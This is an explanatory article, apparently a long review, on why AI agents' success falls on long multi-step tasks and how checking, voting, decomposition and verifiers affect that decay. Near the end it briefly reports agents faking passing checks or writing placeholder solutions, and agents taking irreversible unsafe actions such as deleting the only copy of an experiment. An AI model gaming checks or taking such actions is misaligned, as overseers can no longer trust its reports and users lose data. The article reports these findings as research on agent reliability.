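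Asking models to recheck the total before each addition helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and its accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without the checks. Rechecking barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't do more than six. The next table gives the results for four leading 2025 models with reasoning, and the constant error rate that would produce each result under the power formula.

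| Model | Additions at 80% success | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The rates count only errors that remained in the final answer, since a reasoning model can correct itself along the way. A list of additions is also easier than most sequences of work, because a model could in principle add many of the numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, where this shortcut isn't thought to exist, and again found that models needed written reasoning to make any progress. They consider improvement on such tasks necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

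Reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at reasoning problems before asking for new answers. Performance dropped by 10–20% across eight kinds of task, and the new attempts tended to contain errors structurally similar to those in the failed ones. The effect persisted even when a model was told that the earlier attempt was wrong, or correctly judged so itself. In some models, repeated rounds of self-improvement made the answers worse.

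The two findings are compatible if the type of mistake matters. A model can ignore a wrong running total, which is just a number, but it may follow the reasoning in a failed solution. An agent debugging software usually faces the second kind of mistake, with its own failed fixes still in its context. The running-sum result may therefore make reasoning agents look more robust than they are.

Sometimes an agent repeats a tool call that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies this behavior in small models. Agent software normally adds the failed call and its error message to the conversation so that the model can learn from them. But the text of the call may itself make a repeat more likely, since earlier research found that the more often a sentence appears in a model's context, the more likely the model is to produce it again.

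### Nine models on four kinds of task

Mittal measured decay across a wider range of tasks, again using programs to check the answers exactly. Three of the four task families give the model instructions one at a time. In one, it updates several account balances; in another, it tracks a variable's value among distractions; and in the third, it applies a series of edits to a short string. The fourth is closer to agentic work. The model must follow a hidden chain of links to a target, and it can find out where each link leads only by inspecting it with a tool.

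Nine models attempted tasks of 2 to 32 steps, producing 10,664 runs. All nine are old or small by the standards of late 2026, including Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the largest, DeepSeek-V3. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task family, Mittal compared three curves: geometric decay (*p*ⁿ), a threshold beyond which success collapses, and a straight line. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of the 36.

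A constant error rate fit the results better than a cliff or a straight line did, but that isn't strong evidence for it, because the comparison didn't include curves whose hazard rate rises or falls gradually. The table shows why this matters, using the success rates of four of the stronger models on the link-following task.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
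| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-link chains but only 13% of the 16-link chains. If its error rate were constant, the eight-link result would imply an error rate of just under 2% per link and about 75% success at 16 links. Either the model was much more likely to fail on later links than on early ones, or the longer chains were harder from the start.

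The samples are small. Every published rate for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate even rose from 7% at four links to 33% at sixteen. But chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 87% to 13%.

Mittal's main evidence for an accelerating hazard rate is that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal reports that accuracy rarely recovered after an error. Lasting errors lower accuracy later in a run even if the hazard rate is constant. For example, if an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 30 steps and every error spoils all the steps after it, average accuracy falls from 95% over the first ten steps to 77% over the last ten. The drop Mittal reports therefore doesn't show that agents become more likely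 to make a first mistake as a run continues.

The study forecasts 42% success at 8 steps, although its mean per-step rate implies 2%. This difference may come from averaging separate curves, which would also explain why the forecast falls only to 24% at 100 steps. Curves with low per-step rates soon reach zero, so almost all of the average at 100 steps comes from the combinations with nearly perfect rates.

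A gap this large is realistic when tasks or models differ. Khanal and colleagues cite a customer-service benchmark on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If every attempt had the same independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would again be 2%.

If Mittal did average curves, the 100-step forecast depends on the rates that short tests measure worst. Even with a constant error rate, a model that completes all 15 of its 32-step runs could have a true success rate of 54% to 100% at 100 steps.

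### Does a shorter context help?

Mittal also varied how the model received the steps. When the full conversation stayed in view, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. When the software kept only recent turns and a summary of the current state, each doubling cut the odds by 50%. Giving all the instructions in one prompt produced nearly the same decline as the full conversation, but from a lower starting point. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than the length of the text, drives the decline.

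Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar change. Keeping only the most recent turns of the running-sum task improved accuracy, and shorter windows kept the model accurate for longer. The task is unusually well suited to this change because it requires only the last total and the next word, so a shorter history removes old mistakes without removing anything useful. In Mittal's tasks, shortening the history may also have removed information or earlier reasoning that the model relied on.

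Mittal's comparison doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the shortened version differed in both length and content. In the planted-error experiment, which varied the two separately, length alone reduced accuracy in smaller models, but hardly at all in the largest ones over 100 turns.

An agent's own notes don't easily replace a long history. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a scratchpad whose contents reappeared in the prompt at every turn. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, the scratchpad made six of ten models perform worse and made no clear difference to the other four. The agents used some of their limited steps to write notes, and the notes took up space in the prompt.

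### A claim of faster-than-geometric decay

The main experiment in *Beyond pass@1* scored whole tasks instead of single steps. Khanal and colleagues sorted 396 tasks into four groups by how long they take people: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each group had equal numbers of software, web research and document-processing tasks. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times with the scratchpad and three times without it, producing 23,392 completed runs.

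Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than they would if errors were independent. In their main example, they treat a task from the third group as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks, so with independent errors it would complete 0.76⁴, or 33%, of the long ones. It completed only 22%.

The same test gives different results for the other models. The table shows selected results without the scratchpad, with predictions calculated from the unrounded rates.

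| Model | Short tasks | Predicted on long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 33% | 22% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74% | 30% | 63% |
| Average of all ten | 76% | 46% | 51% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Raising the average short-task rate to the fourth power would give a prediction of 34%, even further below the observed 51%, but averaging the ten separate predictions is fairer because the models differ so much. After allowing for uncertainty in both the short and long results, only Mistral Small 24B clearly differs from its prediction, which it beat, and the other gaps could be due to chance. Mistral Nemo fell well short of a similar prediction for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, with 12% instead of 29%, but the study as a whole doesn't support faster-than-geometric decay.

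The factor of four is doubtful. In human time, a one-hour task is 20 times as long as a three-minute task, and using a factor of 20 would bring the predicted success rate for an average model close to zero. Success also stopped falling for tasks longer than two hours, where it averaged 52%.

Differences between kinds of work explain much of this pattern. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while the score on document tasks, which often need few tool calls even when they are long, fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

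One result does suggest that long tasks differ from a series of short ones. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on the longest tasks. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues take this as evidence that one error leads to another, but mistakes in later subtasks can't cause a failure on the first. A simpler explanation is that longer tasks are harder from the beginning.

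The paper also reports that the two models with the best scores on the longest tasks had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs. Its automatic test flags a meltdown when the variety of tools in five consecutive calls exceeds a threshold, which at the published setting requires at least four different tools. Using that many tools may indicate confusion, but it could also be productive work. The test would also never flag an agent stuck repeating one call.

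### How long runs go wrong

Diagnosing individual runs can reveal details that the averages can't. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. It covers web browsing, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Most of its 3,100-plus runs came from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

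Success rates fell sharply after small increases in task length. In the robot-arm tasks, the GPT-5 agents succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest level, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rates were 96%, 26%, 11% and 4%. The levels don't contain equal numbers of actions, so these results can't show whether the hazard rate rose or fell.

For the web and operating-system tasks, Wang and colleagues started from tasks on which GPT-5-mini had a 100% success rate in a preliminary run. This ensures that the original tasks are solvable, but it also selects tasks on which the model may have been lucky. Part of any drop in success at the next level could therefore occur because the model was not as lucky again.

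A language model then helped sort the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on 40 test cases. Execution problems, such as bad plans, misread instructions and accumulated errors, made up 72.5% of failures. Forgetting, limited memory and false assumptions made up the other 27.5%. The categories overlap in practice. For example, an agent may choose a bad plan after forgetting a constraint.

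In one run, an agent had to find the total of the latest cancelled order in an online shop. It opened the order page but left for the video games section without checking the total, and later repeated the mistake. At step 32 it read the correct amount, $365.42, but returned to the video games section without reporting it. The run ended at the 60-step limit with no answer. The agent had completed the essential step correctly, so a score for that step alone would have missed the failure.

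This run resembles self-conditioning, and Sinha and colleagues looked for similar cases in a public collection of failed runs. They estimate that the pattern fits 20% of failures on GAIA (a benchmark for general assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site, and 48% in a text-based household simulator. These estimates are judgements based on written failure reports. An agent might repeat a mistake because it saw the mistake in its history or because the problem that caused it was still there, and only an experiment can show which.

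*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before it became visible. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In a similar case from another collection, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

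An early median doesn't mean the hazard rate falls. After a mistake, an agent may continue for a long time without noticing, and the extra steps make the mistake look early as a share of the run. The study also includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents made similar mistakes and recovered.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that after an agent had recovered from one error by itself, it also recovered from 57% of later errors: 76% of those of the same type and 48% of those of a different type. Recovering from the same type of error again usually took no more steps than the first time. This suggests that earlier mistakes can help an agent if its history also contains the correction.

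Recovering from an error may not have caused the improvement, because an agent that recovers once may be a better agent or have an easier task. The result is also consistent with the planted-error experiment, in which the wrong answers stayed uncorrected. Together, the results suggest that an error's effect on later steps depends partly on whether the agent corrected it.

### Rising within runs, falling across tasks

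Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found no general theory of how agents fail on them. They describe independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline that researchers use to detect departures from it. In their view, actual results are often bimodal, with most runs either going well or derailing completely.

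In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to the context window filling up.

A constant hazard rate can also produce bimodal results. If an agent has the same small chance of derailing at every step and never recovers, each run will end up either intact or ruined. Warning signs before a failure are stronger evidence against a constant rate. Chen and colleagues cite research that detected strain in coding agents' runs before they failed, so the risk was higher at some moments than at others.

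The hazard rate can rise within each run but appear to fall when runs from different tasks are pooled. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, suppose that any error ends the run and that the error rates still start at 0.1% and 5% per step but then increase steadily, doubling over 100 steps.

| Steps completed | Error rate on easy tasks | Error rate on hard tasks | Error rate across all surviving runs |
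|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 5.0% | 2.55% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 5.5% | 2.11% |
| 50 | 0.15% | 7.5% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 0.20% | 10.0% | 0.20% |

The agent becomes less reliable on every task, yet the overall error rate falls to less than a tenth of its initial value because runs on hard tasks drop out. Researchers who score steps separately can detect the loss of reliability only if they also compare tasks of similar difficulty. Unlike an average over a varied set of tasks, the running-sum experiment does this by design.

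Longer tasks may also be harder from the first step, as Zhao found in arithmetic tests of two open models. In all four experiments, doubling the task length lowered accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of items in the prompt, even though these added only 144 tokens for one model. With the lists held fixed, asking for more steps had little effect on that model but still reduced the other's accuracy.

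The finding limits how well short tests can predict performance on long tasks. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps in 20-step tasks may have a higher error rate on the first 20 steps of a 200-step task, even before any fatigue-like decline or self-conditioning begins.

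## Do checking, decomposition and tools flatten the decay?

An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and fixes its code has made an error but lost only a few minutes. The formula *p*ⁿ treats that error as fatal. To allow for repairs, let *e* be the chance of an error at each step, and *c* the share of errors that the agent, a tool or a reviewer repairs before they do lasting damage. If every other error ends the task, the hazard rate is

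*e*(1 − *c*).

The table shows what this means for an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong.

| Share of errors repaired | Remaining error rate | Success over 100 steps | Depth at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 95% | 1,386 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

Repairing 95% of errors (*c* = 95%) lets the agent go 20 times as deep. Depth is inversely proportional to the share of errors left unrepaired, so raising *c* from 90% to 95% doubles it, just as raising *c* from zero to 50% does.

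Success still falls to zero in this model, but later. Mittal concludes that every AI model must drop below any reliability target on a long enough task, but that follows only if some errors are permanent. In Miranda's model, where runs that go off track can return, success levels off instead. As the number of runs off track grows, so does the number returning, until as many return as leave.

Real tasks probably contain both kinds of error. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps. One error in 20 is permanent, and after any other error the agent has a 20% chance per step of getting back on track. The table shows the chance that the agent is on track when the task ends.

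| Steps | No recovery | Every error reversible | One error in 20 permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 95% | 0.8% |

The permanent errors hardly matter over 100 steps but determine the outcome over 10,000, so a short test could make an agent's success rate look stable when it isn't.

### How often do agents recover?

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* measured how often real agents go off track and recover. After a correct step, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time on software tasks and 5.3% of the time on terminal tasks. After a wrong step, these rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. If every correct step meant the agent was back on track, 95% of software runs and 89% of terminal runs would be on track at any point in a long task.

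Actual outcomes were much worse, especially on terminal tasks. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. A step can be correct while earlier damage remains, and the last step was correct in 84% of failed runs. The rate at which agents return to correct steps therefore overstates *c*, because an error counts as repaired in *c* only if the damage is gone.

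The software agents recovered more often even though they were worse at noticing mistakes themselves. Their own reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message exposed it anyway, and a passing test confirmed the fix. The terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to guide a repair. This difference in feedback plausibly explains the gap in recovery, but the two groups also faced different tasks, and terminal mistakes may be harder to fix.

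Recovery was rarer still in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which had six computer-use agents take over workflows after an error had occurred. Across three test conditions, recovery rates ranged from 4.5% to 10.0% of the 2,250 error states, which pool all six agents and several takeover points. In the condition with the lowest rates, the agents recovered from 7.0% of errors confined to one application, but only 2.5% of those spread over three or more. When an error had crossed applications, no agent recovered without going back to the application where the error began. If *c* were 4.5%, the 50% depth in the first table would rise only from 69 to 72 steps. However, tests that start from an existing error leave out the mistakes that agents fix at once.

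*Lost in Recovery* (2026) likewise found that computer-use agents lack the tendency and the ability to recover on their own. Accurate recovery raised their success on whole tasks, but a poor attempt can take an agent further off course.

Agents may also detect an error without fixing it. In 31% of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a problem was flagged but never fully fixed. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the mistake. Restoring a saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake. These figures come from an AI annotator and cover only failed runs.

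### What would perfect repair achieve?

One way to isolate the effect of uncorrected errors is to fix each error before the next step and compare the result with a normal run. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends this comparison because low success on long tasks may result from compounding alone, or something about the longer run may also make the work harder.

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on chains of one to eight tool calls. The model always continued from a correct history in one condition, and from its own answers, right or wrong, in the other. The table gives the average accuracy per call for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

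| Calls in the chain | Earlier errors repaired | Earlier errors left in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 69% | 59% |
| 4 | 60% | 37% |
| 6 | 57% | 18% |
| 8 | 54% | 17% |

Perfect repair made the decline much less steep but didn't eliminate it, which is consistent with the separate effect of length in the running-sum experiment. The strongest models showed little difference because they had few errors to repair; Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 steps.

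The experiment also exposed a problem with scoring each step against a fixed answer key. The tools calculated their outputs from hidden constants, so after one wrong call the model could not work out the values in the key. As a result, none of 580 wrong steps was followed by a step scored as correct. A model that corrected a fifth of its errors would have received the same score as one that corrected none.

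Noorain and colleagues then rescored the calls by whether each one continued correctly from the value the model actually held. After an error, accuracy was 15% lower for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% lower for another small model, rather than falling to zero. Both estimates are imprecise, but a step-level reliability curve based on a fixed answer key can show zero recovery purely because of how researchers score it.

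### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took step-by-step error correction to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed with more.

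The researchers' system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, returns one move and the resulting position.

The software discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both are signs of faulty reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The software then keeps sampling answers to the same prompt until one answer leads every other by *k* votes, and puts the winning position into the next prompt.

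Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. Any sequence of votes that gives the correct answer a lead of *k* contains *k* more correct votes than wrong ones. Swapping the correct and wrong votes produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one, and the same ratio holds for every such pair. The probability that the correct answer wins is therefore

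1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

When errors are rare, this reduces the error rate per step from *e* to about *e*^*k*. Raising the resulting success rate per step to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Lead required (*k*) | Success if 1% of answers are wrong | Success if 0.1% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
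| 4 | 99% | over 99.999% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move. If 1% of answers were wrong, a lead of three would equal repairing 99.99% of errors in the earlier model.

Reaching a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, or just over three when *k* is 3 and *p* is 0.99. The lead needed for a given success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With *p* at 0.99 and a target of 90%, the required lead is two for a thousand steps, four for a million and five for a billion. The total number of votes for *s* steps therefore grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, only a little faster than the number of steps.

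The method becomes impractical if each call covers many moves. At 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would get 1,000 moves in a row right, so the votes would almost never agree. With one move per call, the error rate hardly changed as the researchers added disks, because no call had to deal with a long history.

Voting also requires different samples to make different mistakes. In two tests on the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. But in the full run, a few positions were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds to settle. The first two votes were both wrong at more positions than chance would predict, especially when overlong or badly formatted answers were counted. Discarding those answers helped mostly by removing many of these shared errors.

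The experiment shows that an unreliable model can carry out a very long plan reliably. It did not test whether a model can find such a plan, because the prompt supplied the strategy and the researchers had divided the work into moves.

### Splitting a task too finely

Working on one move at a time can also prevent recovery. A call given only the current position has no record of how that position arose, so it can't undo an earlier mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) calls this the no-recovery bottleneck.

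They studied it with Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of pieces at opposite ends of a row must swap places by sliding and jumping. With *n* pieces on each side, the solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when *n* = 13. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt explained the strategy.

Errors in this puzzle were concentrated on a few hard moves. The reasoning model o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but with 12 or more pieces on each side, it got some moves wrong more than half the time. In these errors, it usually chose the right move but miscopied the board, leaving one piece out of a long row of identical ones.

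Voting makes such moves less reliable. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong answers agree, the correct one wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead. A high average accuracy can hide this problem, since a single move with less than a 50% chance of being right is enough to stop the run.

More context can help on these moves. With 15 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and predicted ahead, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

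Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition), uses this effect. It samples several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards predictions that contradict moves already made, then collects votes on the next move from the remaining predictions until one option leads by three votes. The table shows success rates for o4-mini.

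| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | One call per move, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With 17 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 solved no puzzles with ordinary voting but 80% with LEAD. But with 14 pieces per side, a Qwen3 model did worse with LEAD, solving 84% of puzzles compared with all of them with ordinary voting.

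Without pooled predictions from different starting positions, o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces per side fell from 76% to zero. At that size, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per puzzle to produce just 195 moves, compared with 1.5 million tokens for ordinary voting.

### Programs and exact tools

A program can remove most of the steps instead of making each one more reliable. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models that had to list every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Giving them the solution algorithm hardly changed where they failed. Splitting the work did not solve the problem by itself either. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked for a fixed number of moves at a time, success still fell as the number of disks rose from three to ten.

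*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. In this preliminary test at one puzzle size, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Writing a program helps because the computer handles the repetition, so a model with a 95% chance of writing a correct program has a 95% chance of solving the puzzle with any number of disks.

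The shortcut works because a well-known rule determines every move in advance. In an investigation or a difficult debugging job, each action depends on the result of the previous one, so a program written at the start cannot replace the whole sequence. Sinha and colleagues point out that tools move work from the model to reliable programs, but the model must still reliably call the right tools in the right order.

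Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested this remaining work directly. The open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 dependent tool calls. Exact tools did all the arithmetic, and the model only had to pass four numbers from one call to the next. With one hosting provider, it produced the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that gave an answer. Another 71 runs gave no answer, though some of these were development runs that the researchers stopped.

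The tools were never wrong, so every wrong answer came from the model's handling of the numbers or the sequence of calls. Getting 21 correct answers out of 34 would imply about one mistake in 400 calls if errors were independent, but the failures were uneven. Nearly half of the runs without an answer stopped within the first 24 calls, and seven long runs skipped the same block of eight rounds.

Pai and Xian also replaced the exact tools with copies of the model, which voted on each calculation. The votes kept the arithmetic reliable, and most of the remaining failures still came from the model passing the numbers along. If that model had made a mistake, correcting every calculation didn't prevent the run from failing. Checking one kind of operation therefore still lets other kinds of errors compound.

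*ToolMATH* (2026) found a similar limit on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell as the number of logical steps increased, even when the model had all the right tools, and irrelevant tools that resembled the right ones made the decline worse. But training can extend the range of tool use. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models that learned to use a search tool on small logic problems could solve much larger ones, with up to 1,000 linked variables.

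### Choosing among finished attempts

An agent can also attempt the whole task several times and have a verifier choose the best attempt. *Locating Hidden Failures* trained a small model, Scout, to judge each step of a run, then used it to choose among attempts by much larger agents.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Scout's choice | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
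| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

The benchmarks differed in how many attempts Scout could choose from, so the gains are not directly comparable. Each figure also averages over tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether Scout helped more on the long ones.

In theory, repairing errors as they happen extends an agent's 50% depth more than choosing among finished attempts. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none of them has a 50% depth of 69 steps. Five independent attempts and a perfect verifier would raise that to 203, while repairing 95% of errors within a single attempt would raise it to 1,386. On a 500-step task, each unrepaired attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time, so all five usually fail and the verifier has no successful attempt to choose.

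When six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were tested as verifiers, the best found the first mistake in only 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. The models' accuracy fell as runs got longer. If checks become less reliable as a task goes on, *c* falls during the task, and a value measured on short tasks will be too high for long ones.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers and reports large gains in some cases and none in others. On a travel-planning benchmark with many simultaneous constraints, GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time and stronger reasoning models about 10%. Adding formal verifiers and critics raised the best result to about 65%. This task is well suited to verification because a program can check a budget or a date exactly.

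A study in the same review tested ten general-purpose agents and found that neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results. One reason was that the agents often couldn't tell which of their attempts had succeeded, and extra attempts help only if something can tell good results from bad ones.

### When repair fails

All of these gains depend on being able to check the work. A test suite or a puzzle's rules can show whether a step was right, but many judgements in research or management have no such check. *Locating Hidden Failures* found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or faked a passing check, most often on open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic test would expose them.

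The work must also divide into pieces of a suitable size. MAKER needed pieces small enough for the correct answer to win a vote, while LEAD needed enough surrounding context to solve the hard pieces. In both experiments, the researchers knew the correct strategy in advance.

Errors that checkers share limit *c*. Suppose 5% of an agent's errors come from misreading the instructions, and every reviewer built on the same model misreads them the same way. However many reviewers vote, *c* can't exceed 95%. For an agent with a 1% error rate, this limits the 50% depth to 1,386 steps. Using a different model for review may help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that models struggled with largely different moves.

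Finally, some actions are irreversible. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures* flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. Given the average run lengths, that is roughly one irreversible unsafe action per 1,600 steps. Some occurred in runs that passed, including one in which an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment. Restoring a saved state doesn't reverse effects outside the agent's own files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which restored agents could repeat payments that had already gone through.

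### Agents that build their own checks

These conditions are less restrictive if an agent can create them for itself, and strong agents increasingly do. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) notes that standard coding systems such as Claude Code and Codex CLI already plan, split up tasks and send work to separate agents for review. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks with better software around it.

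*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that several strong models also write their own tests while repairing software. Such tests can reveal unusual cases and help locate a fault, but a test based on a wrong expectation can misdirect the repair. Their long-term value is also uncertain because nobody yet knows how much maintenance they will need, according to *Beyond Test Presence* (2026).

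Stronger evidence comes from *VeriHarness* (2026), in which a model checks its own work. The system compares several attempts, looks for evidence in the files and the rest of its environment to settle disagreements, challenges answers on which all the attempts agree, and then revises the work. Across five benchmarks, this raised average performance by more than six points over a single attempt for each of two models. Checking procedures that the system developed from feedback worked better on new tasks than procedures written by people.

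This fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence. VeriHarness didn't need a stronger model as the judge, but it needed an environment where it could test its claims.

The evidence that agents can find good decompositions is weaker. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version of MAKER in which some agents proposed ways to split large multiplications and others voted on the proposals. The results were promising but preliminary. *PARC* (2025) describes a coding agent that plans, assesses and corrects its own work on long projects, but its evidence is mainly case studies.

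If self-checking keeps improving, a forecast based only on how often agents make errors will underestimate their progress. Suppose each new generation of agents halves both *e* and the share of errors that slip through. The depth at a given success rate then quadruples with each generation, but a forecaster who tracks only *e* expects it to double. *c* is also hard to measure, because a failure to recover doesn't show that recovery was impossible. *Failure as a Process* (2026) labels a coding agent's error unrecoverable if that agent didn't recover from it, though a better agent might have.

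## How well has the time-horizon trend forecast progress?

Better self-checking lengthens the time horizon, so the trend includes its effect without anyone having to measure *e* or *c*. Unlike forecasts based on single steps, the trend also has a public record. METR has published three versions of the trend since March 2025, and growth was faster in each new version than in the one before.

| Version | Tasks | Doubling time | Leading 50% horizon |
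|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 7 months, for models since 2019 | 59 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| January 2026 | 228 | 4.3 months, for models since 2023 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| November 2026 | Expanded with far longer tasks | 3.6 months | About a working week (models including GPT-6 Astra) |

The figures in the last row come from Faisal, who reports on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

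### Why the measured pace changed

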